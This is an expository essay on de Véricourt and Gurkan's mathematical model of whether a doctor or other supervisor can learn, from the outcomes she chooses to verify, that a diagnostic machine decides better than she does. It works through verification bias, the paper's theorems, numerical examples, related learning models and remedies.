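# Can a supervisor learn whether a machine decides better? The model of Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan

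## The question and the assumptions of the model

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan ask whether a person who supervises a machine can learn from experience which of the two decides better. Their example is a biopsy. A doctor examines a patient, a diagnostic machine gives its own reading, and the doctor decides whether to take tissue. If she does, the laboratory tells her whether the patient was ill, and so whether the machine was right. If she doesn't, she learns neither. Even after thousands of patients, she can judge the machine only on those she chose to biopsy.

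That choice depends on what she already thinks of the machine. A doctor who trusts it skips the biopsy when it finds nothing, so she never hears about the cancers it missed. If she distrusts it, she ignores its alarms on patients who look healthy to her and doesn't find out when it was right about a cancer. The paper models mathematically how her beliefs affect the evidence she sees and how that evidence changes her beliefs. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that such a supervisor may waver forever over a machine that is better, or come to believe that a worse machine is better.

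Both authors were professors of management science at the business school ESMT Berlin when they wrote the paper. They submitted it to the journal *Management Science* in May 2022, and the first working paper, about 42 pages long, came out on 23 May. By 8 December the revised version was about 54 pages long. The journal accepted the paper in February 2023, put it online that May, and printed it in January 2026 in a special issue on how people and algorithms work together. The editors had sent out the call for papers for that issue in 2021, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

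### Why experts overrule better machines

Machines outperform experts at many prediction tasks. Tschandl and colleagues (2019), cited by de Véricourt and Gurkan, compared machine-learning algorithms with human readers on images of pigmented skin lesions, and the best algorithms did better. Yet professionals who have such a system sometimes overrule it, even when it is more accurate than they are.

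The usual explanation is "algorithm aversion", a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm aversion* (2015). Their subjects became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The term's meaning has since widened. ESMT Berlin's press release on de Véricourt and Gurkan's paper, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), treats algorithm aversion as an inherent mistrust of machines, which is more than the 2015 experiments showed.

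De Véricourt told ESMT Berlin that this mistrust "may not be the sole reason" people systematically override algorithms. He and Gurkan offer a second cause, a shortage of evidence. Dietvorst's subjects saw how the forecasts turned out and still judged the algorithm too harshly. The supervisor in the model correctly weighs every outcome she sees, but she sees only some of them. If the model is right, a doctor with no prejudice against machines could spend years overruling one that decides better than she does.

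### Verification bias

Medical statisticians met the same problem, which they call verification bias, decades earlier when they tried to measure how good diagnostic tests are. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) described how such studies go wrong when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination. Begg and Greenes (1983) treated this as a selection problem and worked out a correction.

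An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. A test is positive for 80 of the ill and negative for 720 of the 900 healthy, so it is right 80% of the time in both groups. The hospital biopsies all 260 patients who tested positive but only one in ten of the 740 who tested negative. The biopsied patients include 82 who are ill, of whom 80 had tested positive, so the test appears to detect 98% of the ill. They also include 252 who are healthy, of whom only 72 had tested negative, so the test appears to be right for only 29% of the healthy. Begg and Greenes's correction here means counting each biopsied negative ten times, which restores the true figures. It works if the hospital chose those patients on the test result alone. If the hospital biopsies no negatives, the correction is impossible.

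De Véricourt and Gurkan take the term "verification bias" from a study of many patients and apply it to one person's learning. They added the term only when they revised the paper. In the abstract of the first working paper, they wrote that the supervisor observes the machine's correctness only if she acts. In the December version, they wrote that she is subject to a "so-called verification bias", meaning that she checks the machine and updates her belief about it only if she acts.

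The newer wording is more exact because it separates the medical fact that the truth stays hidden without a biopsy from the assumption that the supervisor then learns nothing. Even an unverified case gives her a little information, because she still knows whether the machine agreed with her, and a better machine agrees with her at a different rate than a worse one. If she also used that information, she would eventually identify the machine correctly.

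### One case, step by step

Cases arrive one after another. Each has a hidden truth, either that acting is right (A) or that not acting is right (NA). The base rate, p, is the share of cases in which acting is right, and it stays constant.

The supervisor forms her own judgement, which the model reduces to a positive or negative signal. The machine gives the same kind of signal. Two numbers describe the accuracy of each. Sensitivity, α, is the chance of a positive signal when acting is right, and specificity, β, is the chance of a negative signal when acting is wrong. The supervisor's are αᴴ and βᴴ (H for human). The machine is one of two types, better (B) or worse (W), with accuracies αᴮ, βᴮ or αᵂ, βᵂ. Its type never changes, so the machine does not improve with practice.

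The model assumes that the two signals are independent given the truth. If a patient has a tumour and the doctor misses it, the machine is no more likely to miss it too. In practice, this assumption can fail because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect.

The supervisor's belief, b, is the probability she gives to the machine being the better type. She combines it with the two signals and the base rate to work out how likely it is that acting is right. She acts if that probability is at least r, the action threshold. In decision theory such a threshold comes from comparing the two possible errors: if missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, r is 10%. When the signals conflict, with hers positive and the machine's negative, the odds that acting is right are

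p/(1−p) × αᴴ/(1−βᴴ) × [b(1−αᴮ) + (1−b)(1−αᵂ)] / [bβᴮ + (1−b)βᵂ].

The first factor is the odds before anyone has looked, the second is the weight of her own positive signal, and the third is the weight of the machine's negative one, averaged over the two types according to her belief. When her signal is negative and the machine's is positive, the odds are

p/(1−p) × (1−αᴴ)/βᴴ × [bαᴮ + (1−b)αᵂ] / [b(1−βᴮ) + (1−b)(1−βᵂ)].

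If she acts, she sees the truth without error and revises b by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If she does not act, b stays the same. Then the next case comes. The model assumes that she never learns the truth about a case in which she did not act, although in a real hospital some missed cancers are diagnosed months later.

### The two conditions

De Véricourt and Gurkan restrict the accuracies in two ways. They call the first condition Informativeness. It requires that any one signal, taken alone, be good enough to settle the decision:

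P(A | −) < r ≤ P(A | +)

This has to hold for the signals of the supervisor, the better machine and the worse machine. Even the worse machine's signal is therefore worth using if no other is available.

The other condition, Substitution, concerns conflicts. Writing the supervisor's signal first and the machine's second, it requires

P_B(A | +, −) < r ≤ P_W(A | +, −)

P_W(A | −, +) < r ≤ P_B(A | −, +)

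where the subscript gives the machine's true type. In words, a supervisor who knew that the machine was the better type would side with it in every conflict, and one who knew that it was the worse type would side with herself. This is what "better" and "worse" mean in the model. It also gives the supervisor's question practical weight, because the right way to settle each disagreement depends on the answer.

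Since she does not know the type, she relies on her belief, b. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that under Substitution there are two cut-off points between 0 and 1. She overrules a negative machine signal when b is at or below b⁻, and she follows a positive one against her own judgement when b is at or above b⁺. When b is very high, she always follows the machine, and when it is very low, she always follows her own signal. Between the cut-offs, she acts only when both signals are positive if b⁺ is larger. If b⁻ is larger, one positive signal from either source is enough.

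### What the supervisor knows and what she will not do

The formulas assume that the supervisor knows the base rate, her own sensitivity and specificity (which few doctors could state), and both accuracy profiles the machine might have. The only thing she doesn't know is which of the two it has. This makes her task easier than it would be in practice, where a doctor would have to estimate these numbers from the same incomplete record. So if she still fails to learn, it is not because she lacks these numbers.

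She also never acts merely to learn. She could order a biopsy on a patient she thinks healthy and use what she learned about the machine on all later patients, but she does not. De Véricourt and Gurkan justify this assumption by arguing that, when the stakes are high, she concentrates on the best choice for the task at hand. This is hard to dispute for a doctor, because the current patient would undergo the biopsy for the benefit of later ones. It is less obvious for a warehouse manager who overrules an ordering system, because a trial would risk only a little stock.

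The assumption has a history in pricing theory. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2012), whose mathematics de Véricourt and Gurkan borrow for part of their proofs, studied a seller who does not know which of two demand curves she faces. If she always sets the price that looks best today, she can get stuck at a price from which she learns nothing more. The seller sees the result of every price she sets, but whether the supervisor sees an outcome depends on her decision to act.

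### A numerical example

Suppose the supervisor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8. The better machine has 0.9 for both, and the worse machine 0.7. Let r equal p, so that she is indifferent between acting and not acting before any signal. The comparison then depends only on the weight of the signals, not on the base rate.

Her positive signal multiplies the odds that acting is right by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A negative signal from the better machine multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The product is 4/9, which is below 1, so she should not act. With the worse machine, the factor for a negative signal is 0.3/0.7 and the product is 12/7, so she should act. When her signal is negative and the machine's is positive, the product is 9/4 with the better machine, so she should act, and 7/12 with the worse one, so she should not. In both conflicts she should follow the better machine and overrule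 the worse one, so substitution holds.

An uncertain supervisor treats the machine as if its accuracy were 0.7 + 0.2b, the average of the two types weighted by her belief b. This equals her own accuracy of 0.8 when b is 0.5, so the cut-offs b⁻ and b⁺ coincide there. In a conflict, she follows the machine when b is above 0.5 and her own judgment when b is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the evidence balances and she acts, because her rule is to act whenever the probability reaches r.

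Setting r equal to p is a convenience, but with these accuracies r has to be close to p. At a base rate of 10%, Substitution holds only for thresholds between about 6% and 16%, so a missed cancer has to be roughly five to fifteen times as bad as a needless biopsy. The model doesn't cover a more cautious doctor with a threshold of 3%. After a negative signal from the worse machine alone, the chance of disease would still be about 4.5%, so she would biopsy anyway, and Informativeness would fail.

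When the supervisor acts, she learns the truth and updates b/(1−b), the odds that the machine is the better type. She multiplies these odds by the probability that the better type would do what the machine did, divided by the probability that the worse type would. Her own signal doesn't affect this update, because once she knows the truth, it carries no further information about the machine.

| Machine's signal | Truth, seen after acting | Odds of the better type multiply by | In the example |
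|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Acting was right | αᴮ/αᵂ | 9/7 |
| Positive | Acting was wrong | (1−βᴮ)/(1−βᵂ) | 1/3 |
| Negative | Acting was right | (1−αᴮ)/(1−αᵂ) | 1/3 |
| Negative | Acting was wrong | βᴮ/βᵂ | 9/7 |

A supervisor who starts at b = 0.5 (odds of 1) moves to 0.56 after a confirmed alarm and to 0.25 after a false one. This asymmetry comes from the types' error rates, not from prejudice. Both types are right most of the time, so a success barely distinguishes them, whereas the worse type errs three times as often as the better. She needs five confirmed alarms to outweigh one false alarm.

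Suppose two doctors, each with a base rate and a threshold of 10%, see the same patient. The patient looks ill to both, but the machine's signal is negative. The first doctor's belief in the machine is 0.6, and the second's is 0.4. The first puts the chance of disease at 8.9%, just under her threshold, and sends the patient home. She learns nothing about the machine, so her belief stays at 0.6. The second puts the chance at 11.1% and orders a biopsy. Her belief falls to 0.18 if the biopsy finds cancer and rises to 0.46 if it doesn't.

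The logarithm of the odds is easier to follow over many cases because multiplications become additions. A confirmed alarm adds 0.25, a false alarm subtracts 1.10, and a case in which she does not act leaves it unchanged. The average change per case is called the drift, and its sign determines which way her belief tends to move. The drift can change as her belief does, because which cases she verifies depends on her belief.

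## What the theorems prove about learning from outcomes

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove four theorems about where the supervisor's belief ends up after many cases. They prove all four using the log odds of her belief. As long as she keeps to one way of deciding, each case adds an independent random step to the log odds, so they follow a random walk. If the average step, called the drift, is positive, the log odds go to plus infinity and her belief goes to 1. If the drift is negative, her belief goes to 0. If it is zero, the log odds swing up and down forever.

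The drift depends on whether her belief lies above both cut-offs, where she obeys the machine, or below both, where she follows her own signal. The zone between the cut-offs has a finite width, so the walk always leaves it eventually. The walk's long-run behavior therefore depends on the sign of the drift above the cut-offs and the sign of the drift below them. De Véricourt and Gurkan first analyze each way of deciding separately, as a benchmark.

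### Always following her own signal

In the first benchmark, the supervisor acts whenever her own signal is positive and merely watches what the machine recommends. Theorem 1 states that she learns its type correctly, at any base rate. Her drift is

p αᴴ [α log(αᴮ/αᵂ) + (1−α) log((1−αᴮ)/(1−αᵂ))] + (1−p)(1−βᴴ) [β log(βᴮ/βᵂ) + (1−β) log((1−βᴮ)/(1−βᵂ))],

where α and β without a superscript are the machine's actual sensitivity and specificity. (The online appendix misprints the second logarithm.) If the machine is the better type, each bracket is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is positive whenever the two differ. If the machine is the worse type, each bracket is minus such a divergence. So the drift always points towards the truth.

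This works because the machine doesn't influence which patients she biopsies. She misses some of the ill. But the two signals are independent given the truth, so the machine does as well on the patients she picks as on the rest, and her biopsies show its true sensitivity and specificity.

In the earlier example, the supervisor's accuracy is 0.8, the better machine's is 0.9 and the worse machine's is 0.7. Both brackets then equal 0.116 if the machine is better and −0.154 if it is worse. The base rate only affects how often the supervisor acts, and therefore how fast she learns. At a base rate of 10%, she acts in 26 cases out of 100, so her drift with the better machine is 0.26 × 0.116 = +0.030 per case.

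### Always obeying the machine

In the second benchmark, the supervisor acts exactly when the machine's signal is positive. Now she sees only its alarms, true and false, so two of the four terms drop out of the drift, which becomes

p α log(αᴮ/αᵂ) + (1−p)(1−β) log((1−βᴮ)/(1−βᵂ)).

When the better type has both the higher sensitivity and the higher specificity, as in the example, the first term is positive and the second negative, and the base rate decides which prevails. Setting the drift to zero gives the critical base rate:

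p/(1−p) = (1−β)/α × log((1−βᵂ)/(1−βᴮ)) / log(αᴮ/αᵂ).

The last ratio is the number of true alarms needed to offset one false alarm. In the example it is 1.099/0.251, or 4.37. For the better machine, (1−β)/α is 0.1/0.9, so the critical odds are 0.486 and the critical base rate, pᴮ, is about 0.33. For the worse machine, (1−β)/α is 0.3/0.7, so the critical odds are 1.87 and the critical base rate, pᵂ, is about 0.65. Under substitution, pᴮ is always less than pᵂ because a positive signal from the better machine must be stronger evidence than one from the worse machine.

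Theorem 2 follows from these signs. If the rate is below pᴮ, the obedient supervisor ends up certain that the machine is worse, even if it is better. If the rate is above pᵂ, she ends up certain that it is better, even if it is worse. She reaches the right answer for both types only when the rate is between pᴮ and pᵂ.

In the example, her trust grows only if more than about 81% of the alarms turn out to be true, because it takes 4.37 true alarms to offset one false alarm. But the share of true alarms depends on how common the illness is as well as on how good the machine is. Even an excellent machine falls short of 81% where the illness is rare, and a mediocre one can exceed it where the illness is common.

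The supervisor does not allow for this, even though she knows the base rate, because she leaves out the cases where the machine gives a negative signal. Her weights for true and false alarms would be correct if she also counted those cases, but she drops them without adjusting the weights.

### When the machine is better

In the full model, the supervisor moves between these two ways of deciding. Theorem 3 covers a machine of the better type. If the base rate is at most pᴮ, her belief that the machine is better oscillates forever. If the base rate is higher, that belief converges to 1 and she learns the truth.

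Suppose the base rate is 10% and she currently trusts the machine. Of every 100 patients, 10 are ill. The machine detects 9 of them and raises 9 false alarms among the 90 healthy, so half of its alarms are false. The true alarms add 9 × 0.251 = 2.3 to her log odds and the false ones subtract 9 × 1.099 = 9.9. Her log odds therefore fall by 7.6 per 100 patients, a drift of −0.076 per patient. The best evidence for the machine is the 81 healthy patients it correctly did not flag. If she had verified them, they would have added 20.4, far more than the false alarms subtract. The one cancer it missed would have subtracted only 1.1.

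So her belief falls below 0.5, and she goes back to her own judgement. Now she biopsies 26 patients in 100, including some for whom the machine's signal was negative, and the machine proves right on nine in ten of them. The drift becomes +0.030, and her belief rises. Once it passes 0.5, she follows the machine's signal again, and the false alarms begin to lower her belief again.

More precisely, the belief is recurrent (Corollary 1), which means that with probability one it keeps returning to the region around the cut-offs and to any range it can reach from there. The supervisor therefore keeps going back to overruling the machine, however long she has worked with it. As de Véricourt and Gurkan write in their abstract, she "never fully ignores but regularly overrules it". When the base rate is exactly pᴮ, the drift while she obeys the machine is zero, and the belief still returns, but the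 average wait is infinite.

Above pᴮ, her belief drifts upward both when she obeys the machine and when she follows her own judgment. Between the cut-offs, the drift can be negative if one positive signal from either source is enough for her to act, so her belief may fall back several times. But whenever it drops to the lowest zone, it drifts up again. Each time it reaches the highest zone, it has a fixed positive chance of never leaving, so after a finite number of visits it stays there.

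This supervisor never permanently rejects a better machine, whatever the base rate. Once she stops trusting it, she follows her own signal, which gives her a fair sample of the machine's work. In the theorems, the bias comes from obeying the machine, and a long spell of following her own judgement corrects it. ESMT Berlin gets this backwards in its press release when it warns that the biased learning "can be reinforced by consistent overriding".

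### When the machine is worse

Theorem 4 covers a machine of the worse type. If the base rate is at most pᵂ, the supervisor's belief converges to 0, so she learns the truth. If the base rate is higher, her belief still converges, but it may go to 0 or to 1, depending on chance.

A clinic might see only patients whom other doctors have already referred, 70% of whom need an operation. The operation is risky, so the surgeon's threshold for operating is also 70%, and she learns whether it was necessary only by operating. If she obeys the worse machine, then of every 100 patients, it correctly recommends surgery for 49 and wrongly for 9. About 84% of its recommendations to operate are right, which is above the 81% needed for her trust to grow, so the drift is +0.024 per patient. The machine also fails to recommend surgery for 21 patients who need it and correctly advises against it for the other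 21, but she never learns these outcomes. The failures would have subtracted 23.1 from her log odds per 100 patients, and the correct advice would have added back only 5.3.

If she distrusts the machine, she operates on the 62 patients in 100 who need surgery in her own judgment. Among these patients she sees the machine fail three times in ten, and the drift is −0.095. The evidence she sees therefore reinforces whichever view of the machine she holds. Each time her belief enters the upper or the lower zone, it has some chance of never leaving, so it crosses between them only a finite number of times.

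The theorem does not give the probability of the wrong outcome, which depends on the surgeon's initial belief. With these accuracies, a surgeon who starts at a belief of 0.5 ends up permanently trusting the worse machine about one time in four. That chance is higher if she starts with more trust.

The table gives the drift per case for both types at three base rates.

| Base rate | Machine | Drift when she obeys it | Drift when she follows herself | Her belief in the long run |
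|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Better | −0.076 | +0.030 | Swings forever |
| 0.1 | Worse | −0.279 | −0.040 | Goes to 0 (right) |
| 0.5 | Better | +0.058 | +0.058 | Goes to 1 (right) |
| 0.5 | Worse | −0.077 | −0.077 | Goes to 0 (right) |
| 0.7 | Better | +0.125 | +0.072 | Goes to 1 (right) |
| 0.7 | Worse | +0.024 | −0.095 | Goes to 0 or 1 by chance |

Since pᴮ is below pᵂ, no base rate produces both failures. Where acting is rarely right, she may never make up her mind about a better machine, but she will recognize a worse one. Where acting is usually right, she will eventually accept a better machine but may also adopt a worse one. At a base rate of 50%, when illness and health are equally common, she learns whether the machine is better or worse.

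Settled distrust is therefore always justified in this model, but settled trust is justified only if the base rate is at most pᵂ. A surgeon in the referral clinic who has trusted her machine for years cannot tell from her own record whether that trust is justified, because both types can produce such a record.

### The same two patterns elsewhere

Similar dynamics appear in work on learners whose model of the world is wrong. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies a decision maker who chooses between two actions and considers two models of their outcomes, both of which may be wrong. She uses Thompson sampling, which means that at each step she draws one of the models at random, with the probability she currently assigns to it, and acts as if it were correct.

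When the two models recommend different actions, the signs of the drift under each action again determine how beliefs behave in the long run. In the case Dai and colleagues call "self-defeating", each model's recommended action produces evidence against that model, so beliefs fluctuate forever. In the "self-confirming" case, each action produces evidence for the model that recommends it, so the learner settles permanently on one model, possibly the wrong one.

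One of their examples is a firm that underestimates how strongly its customers react to price. It is unsure whether demand is high, which would call for a high price, or low, which would call for a low one. When it charges the high price, it sells less than either model predicts, which favours the low-demand model. When it charges the low price, it sells more than either predicts, which favours the high-demand model. If true demand lies in an intermediate range, the firm never stops switching between the two prices.

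The doctor with the better machine and a 10% base rate is in the firm's position, and the surgeon with the worse machine is in the self-confirming position. But de Véricourt and Gurkan's supervisor differs from both in that she follows a fixed rule and draws nothing at random. The larger difference is that one of her two hypotheses about the machine is true. Dai and colleagues point out that a learner normally converges on the true model if it is among those she considers and her data are enough to distinguish it from the others. The supervisor still fails to do so because of how she treats unverified cases.

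### How much the failures cost and how long learning takes

A limit theorem describes what happens after infinitely many cases. It doesn't measure the harm done along the way, and supervisors who "swing forever" can perform very differently from one another.

The hesitating supervisor's log odds keep returning to the same level, so their average change over a long period must be zero. At a base rate of 10%, they drift down by 0.076 per case while she obeys the machine and up by 0.030 while she follows her own judgment, so she ends up obeying in about 28% of cases. The better machine makes 10 errors per 100 patients and she makes 20, so this mix produces about 17, and she gets little more than a quarter of the improvement that the machine offers.

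At a base rate of 32%, just below pᴮ, the same calculation shows that she obeys the machine in about 95% of cases, with about 10.5 errors per 100. Under Theorem 3, this is a failure to learn, as it is at 10%, but it would make very little difference to patients. The hesitation causes serious harm only when the base rate is well below the critical rate. At a base rate of 1%, she obeys the better machine in only about 18% of cases.

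Wrongful adoption does more harm than hesitation to those it affects, because it is permanent. The surgeon who settles on the worse machine makes 30 errors per 100 patients for the rest of her career, instead of the 20 she would have made alone. Her loss is the full difference between the two error rates. The hesitating doctor's loss is that difference multiplied by the share of time she uses the worse method, a formula that also appears in Dai and colleagues' analysis.

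The theorems also don't establish how fast a supervisor learns. At a base rate of 50%, a supervisor who starts undecided about a better machine needs about 80 cases on average to become 99% sure of it. At 33%, just above pᴮ, Theorem 3 guarantees that she will learn the truth, but while she obeys the machine, her log odds rise by only about 0.001 per case on average. A single false alarm cancels the average gain from a thousand cases. Over a working life, nobody could distinguish her from a supervisor at 32%, who will hesitate forever according to the theorem.

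## Which assumptions the result depends on

The supervisor's failures depend mainly on the assumption that her belief stays the same whenever she does not act. Missing outcomes alone would not cause them. In their online appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan let her also draw the correct inference from the cases she did not verify. Their Proposition 1 states that, at any base rate, she then learns whether the machine is better or worse. She also learns this if she sees every outcome.

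### What an unverified case reveals

When the supervisor does not act, she still knows her own signal and the machine's. Proposition 1 has her multiply the odds of the better type by

P_B(her signal, the machine's signal) / P_W(her signal, the machine's signal),

the probability of that pair of signals with the better machine divided by its probability with the worse one.

In the running example, with a base rate of 10%, the better machine raises 18 alarms per 100 patients and the worse machine raises 34, 7 for the ill and 27 for the healthy. The better machine therefore gives a negative signal 82% of the time and the worse one 66%, so a negative signal is mild evidence for the better type. It multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 1.27 (0.650/0.510) if the supervisor's own signal is also negative, and by 1.13 (0.170/0.150) if hers is positive.

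When she obeyed the better machine and counted only its alarms, her log odds fell by 7.6 per 100 patients. Counting the 82 negative signals as well adds 17.9, so her log odds rise by 10.3 instead. With the worse machine, the 66 negative signals add 14.2 but the alarms subtract 27.9, so her belief still correctly falls. If she had biopsied all 100 patients of the better machine, her log odds would have risen by 11.6. Correct inference achieves almost nine-tenths of that increase without any extra biopsies.

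The general proof works because the probabilities of everything the supervisor can observe now add up to one. Her drift is then a complete Kullback-Leibler divergence if the machine is better and the negative of such a divergence if it is worse, so it always has the right sign.

The base rate determines what a negative signal implies about the machine. At 50%, both machines raise an alarm in half of all cases, so the number of alarms doesn't help the supervisor tell which type she has, but she learns from the verified cases anyway. At 70%, the better machine raises 66 alarms per 100 cases and the worse one 58, so a negative signal is evidence against the machine. Negative signals would correct the surgeon in the referral clinic who trusts the worse machine. Per 100 patients, the outcomes she sees add 2.4 to her log odds, and the negative signals would subtract 11.7.

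She does not have to make this inference perfectly. In Theorem 8, she gives the evidence from unverified cases a fraction ε of its proper weight, where ε = 0 is the original model and ε = 1 is the case in Proposition 1. If the machine is better and the base rate is below pᴮ, she hesitates forever when ε is at or below a threshold εᴮ and learns the truth when ε is above it. If the machine is worse and the base rate is above pᵂ, she may still end up trusting it when ε is below a threshold εᵂ. In the example, εᴮ is about 43% at a base rate of 10% and 48% at a base rate of 1%, and εᵂ is about 21% at a base rate of 70%, so half the proper weight would be enough in all three cases.

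### Whether she really "may never know"

So the paper's title is true of a supervisor who disregards most of what her unverified cases could teach her, but not of everyone who has her records. In the abstract of the first working paper, de Véricourt and Gurkan wrote that their results highlight "fundamental limitations in determining whether machines make better decisions than experts". They were right to drop that phrase from the revised abstract, because in their model the obstacle is the supervisor's reasoning, not a lack of information.

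But Proposition 1 assumes that the supervisor knows the base rate and all the accuracies. Suppose the makers of a machine set it to raise an alarm at the slightest doubt, giving it a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.77. If the base rate and the threshold are both 10%, she should obey this machine in every conflict. But it raises alarms for about 30% of patients, which is close to the worse type's 34%. If she considers only the two types in the example, she will become certain that the machine is the worse one, even if she sees every outcome. The supervisor who ignores unverified cases would do slightly better, since she would only hesitate.

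Simulations in *2-Step Agent* (2026) show a similar danger. A Bayesian decision maker uses a machine-learning model's predictions to revise her beliefs about how well a treatment works. Certain mistaken prior beliefs lead her to misread the gap between the prediction and what she expected, and the outcomes are worse than if she had never had the prediction. Better inference from a machine's signals therefore helps only a decision maker who knows roughly what signals to expect.

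### Two kinds of distrust

De Véricourt and Gurkan add distrust to the main model in two ways, one affecting how the supervisor decides and the other how she learns.

In the first version, she gives extra weight to her own judgment. She acts if

λ P(A | her signal) + (1−λ) P(A | the machine's signal, b) ≥ r,

where λ is the weight on her own signal. Theorem 5 states that the pattern of results and the critical base rates stay the same, provided λ lies within certain limits. The limits ensure that she would still obey a machine she knew to be better and overrule one she knew to be worse. Her cut-offs move, but the drift above and below them does not change, and the long-run results depend only on that drift.

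These limits can be so tight that no weight satisfies them, which makes Theorem 5 less reassuring than it first seems. In the example where the base rate and the threshold are both 10%, she must put a weight of more than 59% on her own signal to overrule the worse machine's alarm about a patient who looks healthy to her. To accept the better machine's negative signal about a patient who looks ill to her, she must put a weight of less than 30% on her own signal. At 40%, she would act on any positive signal from either source, whatever she thought of the machine, and her belief would go to 0 even if the machine were better. If the threshold were 14% instead, weights between about 37% and 43% would satisfy both limits.

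In the other version, the supervisor decides as before but multiplies the effect of each machine error on her log odds by a factor μ of at least 1. This resembles how harshly Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's subjects judged machine errors. Theorem 6 gives the values of μ at which the long-run result changes. The values for the example are below.

| Weight on errors (μ) | Better machine, base rate 10% | Better machine, base rate 70% | Worse machine, base rate 70% |
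|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | Hesitates forever | Learns the truth | Trusts or rejects it by chance |
| 1.25 to 2.06 | Hesitates forever | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
| 2.06 to 4.80 | Rejects it | Trusts or rejects it by chance | Learns the truth |
| Above 4.80 | Rejects it | Rejects it | Learns the truth |

At a base rate of 70%, it helps if the surgeon judges the machine a little harshly, because this offsets a sample biased in the machine's favor. When she follows the worse machine, its correct recommendations to operate add 12.3 per 100 patients to her log odds that it is the better one, and its wrong ones subtract 9.9. If she counts each error one and a quarter times, the two balance, and with any greater weight she eventually stops trusting the worse machine.

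If the supervisor judges the machine's errors too harshly, she misjudges the better machine even when she follows her own signal and sees a fair sample of its work. For every ten cases she verifies, the machine is right in nine and wrong in one. The nine successes together add 2.26 to the evidence in its favor, and the error subtracts 1.10 times μ, which measures her harshness. When μ is above 2.06, the error outweighs the nine successes. At a base rate of 10%, she then always ends up rejecting the better machine, so in this version settled distrust no longer proves that the machine is worse. With μ at 1.5 and the same base rate, she still hesitates forever, but she obeys the better machine in only about 11% of cases, compared with 28% without the bias.

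### The hot stove effect

Psychologists have a related explanation for lasting distrust, the "hot stove effect". Someone disappointed by a restaurant stops going there and never finds out whether the cook was having a bad day. If the first meal was unusually good, she goes back and corrects her impression. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that this negative bias remains even if disappointment makes people sample less rather than stop. In his example, learners draw two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. They draw ten more if the average is positive and only one more if it is negative. About 59% end up with an average below zero.

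De Véricourt and Gurkan's supervisor is in nearly the opposite position, as long as she weighs errors correctly. Her sample narrows when she trusts the machine, so the mistakes that can become permanent are overestimates of the machine.

Willingness to act merely to learn does not guarantee that someone learns the truth. *Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) studies a walker who must repeatedly choose between crossing grass that may hide a snake and taking a long detour. He learns whether there was a snake only if he crosses. He follows the best possible strategy, taking the future value of information into account, yet after a bad encounter he may switch to the detour forever while overestimating a rare danger. But the walker learns nothing on the detour, whereas the supervisor still sees the machine's signal when she does not act, which makes Proposition 1 possible.

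### Machines that complement the supervisor

Up to this point, the right way to settle a conflict was either always to side with the machine or always to side with the supervisor. In Theorem 7, de Véricourt and Gurkan consider machines whose strengths complement hers. The C+ type has higher sensitivity but lower specificity than she does. It misses few cases but raises many false alarms, so she should act only if both signals are positive. The C− type has lower sensitivity but higher specificity, which makes its alarms reliable but means it misses more cases, so she should act if either signal is positive. The belief b is now the probability that the machine is C+.

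If the machine is C+, the supervisor always learns that it is. If it is C−, she can't count on recognizing it at any base rate. At or below a critical base rate, pᶜ, she wrongly becomes certain that the machine is C+. Above pᶜ, chance determines whether she ends up with the right or the wrong answer.

Suppose C+ has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and C− has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. Once the supervisor leans strongly towards C+, she orders a biopsy only when both signals are positive, so every biopsy follows a machine alarm. C+ raises more alarms than C− among both the ill and the healthy. Her belief in C+ therefore rises whatever the biopsy shows, since a confirmed alarm multiplies the odds of C+ by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, and a false alarm multiplies them by 0.30/0.05, or 6.

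pᶜ is about 13% with these accuracies if the supervisor's own sensitivity and specificity are 0.8 and her threshold equals the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, a doctor with a C− machine will therefore end up requiring two positive signals when one should be enough. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, she will miss 44 cancers instead of 6, but order only 9 needless biopsies instead of 216. If a missed cancer is as harmful as nine needless biopsies, as her 10% threshold implies, the total harm equals that of 405 needless biopsies, compared with 270 if she used the machine properly and 360 if she ignored it. Of the model's failures, only this one leaves her patients worse off with a useful machine than with none.

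In their abstract, de Véricourt and Gurkan also call their findings "a novel explanation for human–machine complementarity", but they do not explain the phrase there. It fits Theorem 3 better than Theorem 7, which they probably do not mean because it assumes complementary skills from the start. In Theorem 3, the hesitating supervisor and the machine both go on influencing decisions indefinitely, even though the machine alone would do better. If that is what they mean, their theory explains why people and machines keep sharing decisions, but it does not show that sharing improves the decisions.

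### What would restore learning

The easiest remedy is to use the negative signals. A hospital that knows its base rate can count how often the machine raises an alarm and compare that with how often a better or a worse machine would raise one. De Véricourt made a similar point when he told ESMT Berlin that people may fail to learn when they rely "solely on the correctness of the machine's predictions", and Gurkan likewise called for "complete learning with the machines constantly, not just selectively".

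If nobody knows what alarm rate to expect, the supervisor can follow her own judgment for a trial period and record what the machine would have advised. This sample is fair by Theorem 1. If the base rate is 10% and the machine is better, a doctor who starts undecided needs about 150 patients on average to become 99% sure that it is. During the trial she makes about 15 more errors than if she had followed the machine's advice from the start.

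A third remedy is to verify a random share of the cases in which she did not act. The following figures use the drift formula from de Véricourt and Gurkan's proofs but do not appear in their paper. Suppose the base rate is 10%, she is obeying the better machine, and she learns only from verified cases. Per 100 patients, the alarms subtract 7.6 from her log odds, while verifying all 82 negative signals would add 19.3. If each check counts once, she must check more than about 40% of the negative signals for her belief to rise. If she weights each check by the inverse of the share she checks, as in Begg and Greenes's correction, any positive share is enough in the long run.

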